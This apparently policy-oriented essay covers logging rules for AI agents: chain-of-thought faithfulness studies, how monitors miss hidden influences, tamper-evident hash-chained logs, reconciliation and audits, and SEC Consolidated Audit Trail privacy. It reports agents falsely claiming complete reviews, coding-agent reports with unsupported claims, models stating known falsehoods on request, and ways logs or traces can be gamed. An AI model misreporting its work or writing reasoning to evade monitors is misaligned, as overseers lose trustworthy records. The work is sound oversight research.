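| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

(Young left out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options, because it rarely changed an answer.)

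The traces were most informative about hints that involved breaking rules and least informative about social pressure. A trace would therefore be fairly likely to show an investigator that an agent had used a stolen password, but less likely to show that it had deferred to a supplier's confident sales pitch.

### Who decides what counts as an admission?

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of Young's cases, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

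The results depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young's main figures come from a language model that read each trace and decided whether the answer depended on the hint. His second method searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint under the main method. A trace can easily mention the professor without showing that his opinion determined the answer. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first by the second method and seventh by the main one.

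*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. That may be a slight overstatement, since Seed-1.6-Flash ranked last of the 12 models under both methods. But a law that required traces with "90% faithfulness" would mean very little unless it also specified the test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A model does many calculations in parallel, and the 2025 version points out that any readable account of them has to be selective. With more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. A hint can also influence a decision through a trace that never mentions it. Suppose a web page recommends a supplier, and the purchasing agent then writes three accurate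 sentences about that supplier's fast delivery and places the order. The sentences did lead to the order, but a reader wouldn't learn about the recommendation from them.

This is a good reason not to call such a trace deceptive, but it doesn't help the investigator much, because an innocent omission loses the same evidence as a deliberate one. A more useful defence is that an incomplete trace can still be worth reading. The evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even though nobody can take them at face value. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it tested, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

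### Agents get their ideas from tools

An agent learns most of what it knows about a task from tool calls, which return web pages, emails and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether receiving information this way affects the reasoning trace. The researchers asked 15 models for advice on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool result.

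Answers matched the user's leanings only 43% to 58% of the time. The researchers then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models it did so less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. At those match rates, some answers might have matched by chance, so a trace that records no tailoring may be accurate. But chance doesn't easily explain why traces recorded tailoring less often when the same words came from a tool.

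The researchers also tried telling the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. But on four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed the user's message without recording it. A company would do better to keep the tool results themselves than to rely on its agent to write down which ones mattered.

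The influence of casual remarks is even harder to spot. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing comment against the option each model had preferred. One comment was that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. When a model switched, a second model, given the comment to look for, read the trace and found the comment's influence in only 16% of cases.

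The rate fell to as low as 5% when the researchers added instructions that a developer might use to reduce bias, such as telling the model to concentrate on price, timing and convenience. The comments still changed the models' choices. A company that gives its purchasing agent such an instruction may therefore make the traces look less biased without reducing bias in the purchases.

### When the model has to write it down

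Traces are more informative when the model can't do a task without writing out the steps. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,657 times 3,286, and their written work then shows how they did it.

Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested this on 11 models by disguising the hint as a calculation. With A as 0, B as 1 and so on, one hint gave the answer as the letter for (D × V + X) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by four. Since 3 × 21 + 23 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 2, the hint pointed to C. When the hint simply stated the answer, models followed it without disclosing it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they picked that answer with no hint. With the disguised hint, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed it generally wrote out the calculation.

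The models may have ignored the harder hints because decoding them took too much effort or was beyond their ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about how open they are by disposition. Duzan and Stickland found a weaker version of the same effect when they split one damaging fact about a company into a chain of links between several companies, which the model had to piece together. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half of the changed decisions.

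As models improve, they can also do harder steps without writing them out. In Dhoot and Hao's test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multiplications in one step that most of the other models had to write out. In the laptop case, the supplier's agent might have read "200" as 200 boxes of ten. Any current model can multiply 200 by ten without writing it down, so even a detailed trace might show a request for 200 laptops followed directly by an order for 2,000.

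### Summaries and final answers

Many companies that use AI agents never see the full reasoning trace. Duzan and Stickland note that developers who use the Claude 4.5 models receive only a summary of the reasoning, and that OpenAI and Google also give customers summaries. If the buyer's agent runs on one of these models, the buyer can keep the summary, but only the model's provider could keep the original. A short summary may well leave out the odd remark about boxes that an investigator needs.

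Keeping only the agent's final answers would lose even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a company that kept only the answers would have no record of the acknowledgement. The model acknowledged the hint only in its answer in 0.5% of cases, in both places in about a third, and in neither in 11.8%.

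### People are bad at this too

People also give unreliable reasons for their actions, so it would be unfair to dismiss agents' reasons for that fault. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way, rather than by observing their own minds. The shopping agent did much the same when it blamed 72 eggs on a line that wasn't in the shopping list.

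Courts listen to people's reasons, but they also test them against documents and other witnesses. Investigators can question an agent too, if they have preserved its context. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, with the original reasoning still in their context. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when the monitor could read the new reasoning as well as the reply, so investigators should ask for both.

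Investigators can also put an agent back in the same situation a hundred times, which they could never do with a trader.

### Running the case again

Suppose an investigator suspects that the supplier's agent ordered 2,000 laptops because of an old note in its memory about boxes of ten. One rerun would prove little, since agents can act differently on identical inputs. The investigator instead runs the case 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, changing nothing else:

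| | Orders for 200 | Orders for 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 70 | 30 |
| Without the note | 94 | 6 |

The note clearly makes the mistake more likely. About six of the 30 mistakes would have happened without the note, so it accounts for the other 24. The chance that it caused the mistake in the original order is therefore roughly 24 in 30, or 80%, assuming the note never prevents a mistake that would otherwise have occurred. The investigator can work this out without the reasoning trace.

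Some influences are visible only over many runs. Duzan and Stickland also had models rate essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing from one to ten, and added irrelevant details, such as that a poet was vegan. They kept only the details that shifted the average score by at least half a point and passed a strict statistical test. This method can show that a hiring agent is biased without showing that a particular applicant who scored six would otherwise have scored seven.

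Replay also requires someone to guess the cause first. An investigator who doesn't suspect the note about boxes won't remove it. The trace is useful here because even an unreliable explanation can suggest which input to change.

### What has to survive

For an accurate replay, the investigator needs preserved copies of the exact model version, its settings, its prompt and everything the model had read, including memories and tool results. The replay should use the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, because web pages change and a new call could repeat the original action, such as ordering another 2,000 laptops.

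Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that companies rarely keep the context window, which is the full text available to the model when it acts. They advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. A log of tool calls may therefore show what happened but lack the information needed to run the case again.

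They use the invented example of a financial adviser's AI agent that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have tampered with the model's training data or with a document the agent consulted, or hidden an instruction in something it read. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be to blame. What an investigator can find out depends on what they can reach:

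| Investigator | What they can examine | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The model and its training data | Whether tampered training data caused the behaviour |
| The advisory firm | Prompts, logs, documents and tool calls | Whether a document or hidden instruction caused it, by replaying the parts the firm controls |
| An outside regulator | Inputs and outputs | How the system behaves from outside, with much less certainty about the cause |

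The regulator has the weakest evidence, although it may have the most important decision to make. The firm's position is also precarious, because the developer can update the model without telling anyone. A replay in December might test a different model from the one that made the transaction in October. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of the model's version as an unsolved problem. A logging rule could address much of this by requiring developers to keep old versions available for investigations, though keeping every version of a large model ready to run would cost money.

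### Patterns and instructions

Investigators can also infer an agent's purpose from a pattern of many actions, as they did with Coscia's trades. Suppose a purchasing agent chose the same supplier in 95 of 100 orders, although a rival offered the same goods for less in 60 of them. Whatever its traces contain, the agent wasn't looking only for the lowest price. An investigator could find this pattern in an ordinary action log, as long as the log included the offers the agent turned down. A single order wouldn't be enough, and even the full pattern might not reveal whether the agent was following a hidden instruction or had learned a bad habit.

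Courts are usually more interested in what people intended than in why the agent acted. The nearest equivalent to the testimony of Coscia's programmer is the agent's prompt. If the company told the agent to favour a supplier owned by the chief executive's brother, the prompt is much better evidence of intent than anything the agent wrote later. Messages between the people who wrote the prompt might be better still, if they were sent on a channel that keeps records.

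### The deal room and the trading desk

Many legal questions don't depend on an agent's reasons, but even those can't always be answered from a log. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can meet a legal duty to record events and still not be enough to support a legal finding.

His example is a firm with two AI agents. Agent A may read files in a "deal room", which holds secret information about companies. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk, which must not receive that information. The log shows that A opened a file and that B later sent a message. The firm permits both actions, so neither entry looks wrong. The legal question is whether information from the file reached the traders, which the log can't show.

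Janssen argues that the log needs two additions: a label giving each entry's legal category, which would mark the file as inside information and the trading desk as a place it mustn't go, and a link showing whether B's message drew on the file A had read. An investigator would need both, because the labels alone wouldn't show whether the secret information had reached the trading desk, and the link alone wouldn't show whether the information that passed between them was secret. Making the log tamper-evident wouldn't supply either addition, and Janssen doesn't think Article 12 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires them.

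Janssen probably overstates when he writes that a record without these additions can raise a suspicion but can't establish the finding. Courts often rely on circumstantial evidence. If B's message named a takeover target three minutes after A opened the file on that takeover, and the traders immediately bought the shares, a judge might need no further link. Janssen plans to test his claim by giving the same cases to three panels of experts. One would see only the log, another would also see the links, and the third would see both links and labels. He hasn't reported results yet.

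Janssen acknowledges that links also have gaps. If agent A summarises the file and the summary doesn't record its source, the connection to the original is lost. The same happens if an employee reads the news on agent A's screen and types it into agent B's.

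## How could a logging rule be gamed, and what would prevent it?

A company could game a logging rule by altering records later, by never recording some events, or by moving activity to where the rule doesn't apply. It could also keep accurate records that nobody can use, or have its agent write reasons meant to please a reader. Cryptography deals with altered records fairly easily. Preventing the other problems mostly requires a second record that the company didn't write, and someone to compare the two.

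Logs can also mislead when nobody is gaming them, because models misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files and checking their tool calls to see which files they had opened. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

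The same thing happens in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' accounts of their sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven.

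A fine gives a company a reason to keep honest logs, but it does not deter a model. The remedy for the model's errors is to have ordinary software write the action log from the tool calls, never from the model's account of them. The company controls that software, however, so it could still game the rule.

### Changing a record later

Brokers can use write-once storage to stop people from altering records. Agent logs more often rely on a *hash chain*, which *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing records of agent runs, traces back to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Each entry stores the hash, or short code, of the entry before it, and that stored hash goes into the calculation of the next one:

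h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash of entry number i.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so take a toy version: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the quantity in the record, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 001. In the laptop case, the supplier's log might contain these three entries:

| Entry | Quantity | Stored hash of previous entry | Calculation | New hash |
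|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepts the task | 200 | 001 | 7 × 1 + 200 = 207 | 207 |
| 2. Draws up the order form | 2,000 | 207 | 7 × 207 + 2,000 = 3,449 | 449 |
| 3. Confirms the order | 2,000 | 449 | 7 × 449 + 2,000 = 5,143 | 143 |

Once the dispute starts, the supplier changes the 200 in entry 1 to 2,000 to make it look as if the buyer asked for 2,000 laptops all along. The hash of entry 1 is now 007, but entry 2 still stores 207, so anyone who redoes the sum will notice. If the supplier changes that 207 to 007, the hash of entry 2 becomes 049, which doesn't match the 449 stored in entry 3. If it also changes the 449 to 049, the chain ends in 343 instead of 143.

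The toy function is easy to fool, since quantities of 200 and 1,200 give the same hash. For a real one such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

### Giving the last hash to somebody else

The supplier's rewritten chain of 007, 049 and 343 is consistent, so only someone who knew that the chain used to end in 143 could detect the change. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a framework for AI agents that test computer security, points out that a hash chain alone exposes only local edits, because someone who rewrites the whole log can recompute every hash.

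The solution is *anchoring*, which means regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider. If the supplier had sent 143 to the buyer on the day of the order, it couldn't later pass off a chain ending in 343 as the original. The outsider needs only the hash, so the records can stay private.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested how much each layer adds. Its software combines the hashes of every 100 events into one batch code and publishes that code on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions, and measured how often a checker noticed:

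| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batch codes | Chain, batch codes and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions for different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so only the anchor showed which one the company had originally committed to.

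Cost is hardly an obstacle. Publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures assume particular fees, which fluctuate. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service may not need a blockchain.

Somebody who takes over the computer can rewrite a batch until it is anchored. A batch of 100 events fills in less than two minutes at one event a second, but takes more than twelve minutes if the agent logs eight events a minute. A rule should therefore probably limit the time between anchors rather than the number of events.

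### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain detects edits, but not omissions or false entries. If the supplier's software had written 2,000 in entry 1 from the start, every hash would match. If it had never written entry 1, the chain would have begun with entry 2. Banks' archives had the same weakness, since they couldn't show which texts had gone through private phones.

The *harness*, the program that carries out a model's tool calls, usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness falsify its records as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed the check on all 28. None of the 16 agent-building frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

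The defence is to capture events with software that the agent and its harness don't control. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the harness started programs and changed files. They compared these recordings with the harness's own log in both directions. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Panels of three people who read the logs without the recordings and decided by majority vote caught only 37% of altered records, and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones.

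A company may still control software that its agent can't. Dai and colleagues assumed that whoever ran the recorders was honest, which is reasonable when guarding against a faulty agent but not against the company itself. They did find one independent check, the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in that test, which matched the recordings exactly.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes getting the second record from the service the agent uses. A payment company, for example, would sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Each receipt takes about half a millisecond to create and fills less than half a kilobyte. But Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted the system, because none has a reason to. A legal duty to issue receipts would give services a reason to adopt it.

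*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes an easier version, in which the agent's own software issues one signed receipt per tool call. The receipts expose a model that invents a call or fails to mention one. They wouldn't stop the company from gaming the log, because the company runs the software and could change it.

### 1,000 calls or 1,012?

An investigator who has two records of the same activity can reconcile them. Suppose a company's log contains 1,000 calls that its agent made to a payment service in November, and the service's log contains 1,012. At least 12 calls are missing from the company's log.

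The true number may be higher, because totals hide errors that cancel out. Matching the calls one by one, using a shared code for each, might give this:

| | In the service's log | Not in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's log | 990 | 10 |
| Not in the company's log | 22 | Unknown |

The company's log is therefore missing 22 calls, and it contains ten that the service never recorded. Those ten might be made up, or they might be requests that failed before reaching the service. The 22 might be payments someone wanted to hide, or automatic retries that the company's software didn't count. After reconciliation, the investigator has 32 entries to look into instead of 2,012.

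*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example that shows why a mismatch between an agent's log and other records doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. A firm's email system shows four messages with attachments from its agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would rule out the last possibility.

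Reconciliation can't detect calls missing from both logs (the bottom-right cell). If the logs lost calls at random and independently, there would be only about 0.2 such calls (22 × 10 ÷ 990), but that estimate doesn't cover deliberate omissions. If the company and the service agree to hide a payment, both will leave it out and the logs will match. Reconciliation also can't find an action that never leaves the company, or a payment through a service the investigator doesn't know about.

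### Moving the activity elsewhere

Bankers moved their business to WhatsApp when their employers recorded other channels. A company that uses agents can also restructure the work to avoid a logging rule. Suppose the rule covers orders above $10,000. An agent could buy 2,000 laptops at $1,000 each in 223 orders of nine or fewer, and none would reach the limit. It could also write a program that places all 223 orders, so that its log contains a single tool call, "run program". Or it could prepare the order and have an employee submit it, so that the company could call it a human purchase.

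A well-drafted rule would define its scope by outcomes, such as a payment or a deletion, regardless of how the software caused them. It would add up related orders over a period. US law similarly guards against splitting cash transactions: banks must report those above $10,000, and it is a crime to split them up to avoid the report. The rule would also cover decisions the software made even if a person approved them, as ESMA does for trading algorithms.

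Companies can also close off unrecorded channels much more completely for agents than banks can for staff, because a bank can't control every phone its employees own. A company can put its agent on a network with one exit and record everything that passes through it. Dai and colleagues did this for the 84 runs in their main test, and no connection got out any other way. The company could also keep its payment passwords in the recording software, so an agent that bypassed the recorder couldn't buy anything.

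None of this stops a company from secretly running a second agent on another network. Only the businesses that deal with that agent would have a record of it. If large sellers refused orders without a log reference, an unlogged agent could buy from fewer sellers.

### Accurate and useless

A log can be complete and accurate but still useless. UBS sent its regulator millions of unnecessary reports, apparently by mistake. A company that wanted to hide something could deliberately flood its log with unnecessary entries, and could probably claim that it was being thorough.

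*Agent Flight Recorder* includes a small test of how much a log's format matters. The researchers planted an incident in an artificial log and looked for the entry showing which safety check had examined a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. At two minutes each, reading them all would take more than two and a half hours. A search of a log with a named field for safety checks returned only the right entry. The researchers chose both the fields and the questions, so real investigations would go less smoothly, but the gap is large.

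Vague labels are an easier way to game a logging rule than flooding the log. Zhao found that the minimum log fields in a draft internet standard for managing agents' identities include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. An entry that described the action only as "send email" would therefore meet the minimum whether the message went to the company's lawyer or to a newspaper.

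A rule can require specific fields, but a drill would also test whether the company can retrieve its records. The regulator could pick an order at random and give the company one day to produce the instruction, the spending limit, the approval and the supplier's reply. A company that can't find them would fail, even if it stores a large amount of data.

Human approvals can be equally empty. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logs a user's click on "confirm", but the separate system that issues permissions has no permission for that email. The click shows only that something happened under the user's account. Zhao proposes that approvals name the recipient and contain a hash of the attachment. This would also expose cases where the agent carries out a different action from the one the person approved, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists among the risks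 to agents' records.

Even a signed approval doesn't show that the signer thought about the action. Zhao suggests that people approve a defined batch of actions together, because asking them about each one may teach them to trust the machine. A company could also occasionally insert a fake order for ten times the spending limit. If the manager approves it, the other approvals in the log are weak evidence that anyone reviewed those actions.

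### Reasons written for the reader

A company can make its agent's reasoning resemble the annuity salesperson's memo by prompting the agent to explain every choice in terms of price and delivery. Some models would comply even when the explanation was false. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when prompted to do so.

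Reasoning can also become less honest without such a prompt. OpenAI found that training a model against its written reasoning can make that reasoning less candid while the misbehaviour continues. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* shows that such training can happen by accident. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or reasoning trace.) Rewarding good news carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a claimed success without checking it rewards the report rather than the work.

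A logging rule could encourage misleading reasoning traces if regulators judged companies by how sensible their agents' reasoning looked, because companies would then have a reason to prefer models that write sensible-looking reasoning. It would be safer to base penalties on what agents did and use their reasoning only as a source of leads, especially since traces already leave out many of the real influences on a decision. A rule could also require companies to keep every version of an agent's prompt, where an instruction to give misleading reasons would be visible, and require developers to disclose whether reasoning traces had affected a model's training.

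*Agent Flight Recorder* goes further and leaves reasoning traces out of its log altogether, partly because they vary between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to store them. This removes the temptation to make the traces look good, but investigators also lose any leads the traces would have given them.

### Checking 300 records

Some false records have no second record to match, so somebody has to investigate them individually. Nobody could do that for a million entries, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. If 1% of a company's records are false, the chance that a randomly chosen record is true is 0.99. The chance that 300 such records are all true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 records will therefore find at least one false one with a probability of

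1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Checking 300 random entries works about equally well for a log of 100,000 entries and a log of 100 million, so random audits are attractive for software that produces many records.

Random checks are bad at catching rare falsifications. If only one record in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding one. If a company falsifies only the record of its worst mistake, a random sample will probably miss it, so auditors should check all the largest payments and deletions and sample only the rest.

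The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them would have a 78% chance of finding one among the 300, and would need to check about 600 to reach 95%. A sample drawn from the log also cannot include missing records. To look for omissions, auditors would have to sample the other party's records, such as the payment service's 1,012 calls, and check that each one appears in the company's log.

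If a company learns which 300 records the auditor wants before it has anchored its log, it can alter them. The auditor should therefore select the records after the company has handed over its latest hash.

### Who should pay for an honest gap?

Dai and colleagues found an unintentional gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing calls in 19 of 28 runs and contained no sign that anything had gone wrong.

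Under strict liability, a company that used this program in good faith would break the rule most days. A safe harbour would protect that company, but might also protect one that noticed the gaps and kept the program because of them.

Zhao argues that a lost log is a record-keeping failure in its own right, and that an auditor shouldn't treat it as proof that the agent broke a policy. That seems right for an auditor, but it could give a supplier an incentive to lose incriminating logs. Suppose the supplier's log would prove that its agent caused the $1.8 million laptop mistake. If the only penalty for losing the log is a $50,000 fine, the supplier saves $1.75 million by losing it.

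A court could remove that gain by presuming that the missing record was unfavourable to the supplier. This would seldom affect honest companies if their gaps were random. A supplier that loses one record in 1,000, and has a dispute of this size over one order in 1,000, would lose the record of a disputed order about once in a million orders. The presumption would cost it an average of $1.80 per order. A supplier that deletes records deliberately would choose those of disputed orders, so it would face the presumption nearly every time.

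Unintentional gaps aren't always random. SWE-agent lost records when the model did something the software didn't expect, which is also when an agent is more likely to cause trouble. A single $1.8 million judgment could ruin a small supplier. The presumption should therefore be open to challenge, for example with the buyer's log or the model provider's copies.

For gaps that nobody disputes, a safe harbour makes more sense than strict liability, as long as it depends on what the company did to find them. A company would qualify if it regularly reconciled its logs with an outside record, reported what was missing before anyone asked, and fixed the cause. The regulator could also set a maximum error rate. That wouldn't work for bankers' texts, but here the payment service's log supplies the total, so the company's 22 missing calls out of 1,012 give an error rate of about 2.2%.

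## Who should hold agent logs, and who may read them?

For most agents, the company that runs the agent should keep the log, regularly give the log's latest hash to an outsider, and give investigators only the records they need. A central database makes it easier to follow a task across companies, but it puts everyone's records in one place. The SEC planned to keep investors' names and tax numbers in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), then spent nearly six years removing them.

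An agent's log can reveal much more than a record of share orders. Before it ordered 2,000 laptops, the purchasing agent may have read the manager's private emails and the supplier's confidential price list, and used the company's account password, all of which could end up in the log.

### Three places to keep a log

| | Central database | Each company | Each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of investigation | One search covers every company | One request per company, often in sequence | Slow, and impossible if the user deleted the log |
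| Risk of theft | One theft could expose everybody | One theft exposes one company's records | One theft exposes one person, but home computers are often badly protected |
| Cost | High, paid through fees or taxes | Storage, plus staff time to answer requests | Low, but the user bears it |
| Holder's reason to edit | Weak | Strong in a dispute | Strong if the user is at fault |

The electronic blue sheets give a rough idea of how long requests take. Brokers have ten business days to answer one, according to the SEC, while the CAT delivers fully linked data after about a week. The difference is small for a single company, but an investigator often learns whom to ask next only from the previous answer. Tracing the cancelled 400 shares from exchange Y to broker B, then to broker A and the customer, would take three requests, or six weeks if each took ten business days. With the CAT, it would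 take one search. A shared task code would make each request quicker to answer.

If every database is equally likely to be broken into, theft exposes the same number of people on average whether records are held centrally or split among companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each hold records on 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. On average, ten thefts a year would expose 10,000 people. A central database with the same risk would expose all one million people about once a century and nobody in other years, which also averages 10,000 a year. Splitting up the records therefore helps mainly if a central database attracts more skilled thieves, or if linked records do more harm than separate ones. Both seem likely, though a central database can also pay for better security.

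Central custody and anchoring hashes both prevent a company from changing a report after sending it, but anchoring hashes is far cheaper. Neither prevents the company from sending a false report.

### Getting the names out

The 2016 plan for the CAT required brokers to report customers' personal details so that regulators could identify suspects quickly. The system stored these details separately from the trades, but someone who got into both parts could have joined them. The SEC withdrew the requirement in three steps:

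| Date | What brokers no longer had to report | Personal details still required |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Tax numbers, full dates of birth, account numbers | Names, addresses, birth years |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax numbers | The same details for foreign people, and for companies where they apply |
| January 2026 | Those remaining details, and companies' tax numbers | None |

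In explaining the 2025 step, the SEC said collecting every investor's name in advance was no longer worth the risk, because attackers had become more sophisticated and regulators could get a name from the broker fairly efficiently when they needed one. The January 2026 order also required CAT LLC to have existing details deleted from the system.

Regulators must now find an account's code in the CAT, work out which broker reported it, and ask that broker by hand for the customer's name, address and birth year. In April 2026 the SEC sought views on a request-and-response system that would send account codes to the right brokers and attach their answers to the trades. It also asked whether brokers could answer automatically. Automatic answers would save time, but they would remove the delay, which provides some of the protection. A regulator who could get any name in a second would have something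 very close to the old database, and so would anyone who stole the regulator's login.

### A code in place of a name

The CAT still has to show when the same person trades through several brokers. Take an invented investor, Mr Ortiz, with accounts at brokers A and B. Each broker converts his tax number into the same interim code and sends that code to a separate part of the CAT. This subsystem converts it again into his customer identifier, say C-5502, which it doesn't share with the brokers. Nobody in the ordinary process has the whole picture:

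| | Ortiz's name | The code C-5502 | His trades at both brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Yes | No | No |
| Conversion subsystem | No | Yes | No |
| Regulator | Only by asking a broker | Yes | Yes |

The conversion needs protecting because tax numbers are easy to guess. There are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, so anyone who knew the method could use a computer to convert them all and look for a match. A company that hashes phone numbers or short messages in its agents' logs has the same problem, unless it mixes a secret key into the hash.

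These identifiers are pseudonyms, although the SEC calls them "anonymized". Someone who knows that Ortiz bought 137 shares of a small company at 10:15 on a Tuesday might find that trade, learn his identifier and then look up all his other trades.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, wants the SEC to drop the identifier for this reason. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the identifier gives each investor a permanent, searchable trading history in a system that must support at least 3,000 users at once. The group's evidence was a leak from the SEC's enforcement files, not from the CAT. An employee opened the files at home without authorisation and let her adult son look at them, and he posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. Prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

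The leak is good evidence that insiders can leak what they are able to open, though it reveals little about whether hackers could get into the CAT. Limiting staff access to particular cases might have prevented it. The New York Stock Exchange argued for keeping the identifier partly because, without it, regulators would send brokers more blue-sheet requests, which would raise costs.

A similar code would work well for companies that use agents, since most already have a registration number, but less well for private users, who have no number that they give to every AI service. One permanent code for everything a person's agents did would also reveal much more than a trading history, because it could connect medical appointments, job applications and messages. It would be safer to give each person a different code at each company and let investigators link the codes only for a stated reason.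 But nobody could then routinely search for one person misusing agents at several companies.

### Is the database constitutional?

Removing the names did not settle whether the government may collect the trades. In 2024 two investors and a think tank sued the SEC in the case now called *Davidson v. Atkins*. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents them, argues in *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) that Congress never authorised the CAT and that the system violates constitutional protections of free association, privacy and due process.

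The US District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to halt the CAT while the case continued. Its *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024) acknowledges that some considerations favoured the investors, but concludes that halting the system would do overwhelming harm to regulated firms and the public. Mondaq's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action But Reporting Must Continue* reports that in July 2025 the judge paused the case until 15 January 2026 so that the SEC could finish reviewing the CAT. A second pause followed, and in July 2026 the SEC asked for a third, which the investors' lawyers opposed. No court appears to have decided yet whether the CAT is constitutional.

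The investors now rely on *Chatrie v. United States*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's location history from Google, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Fourth Amendment’s Future Hasn’t Been Written Yet*. The New Civil Liberties Alliance reads the decision as forbidding widespread digital surveillance. That reading goes further than the holding, because the Constitution bars only unreasonable searches. A judge might also distinguish a phone's movements from trades that a broker reports.

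A government database of agent logs would be harder to defend than the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), because it could show what people ask, read and plan. Direct government control would also weaken the argument that private bodies hold the data. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would put the CAT under direct government control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

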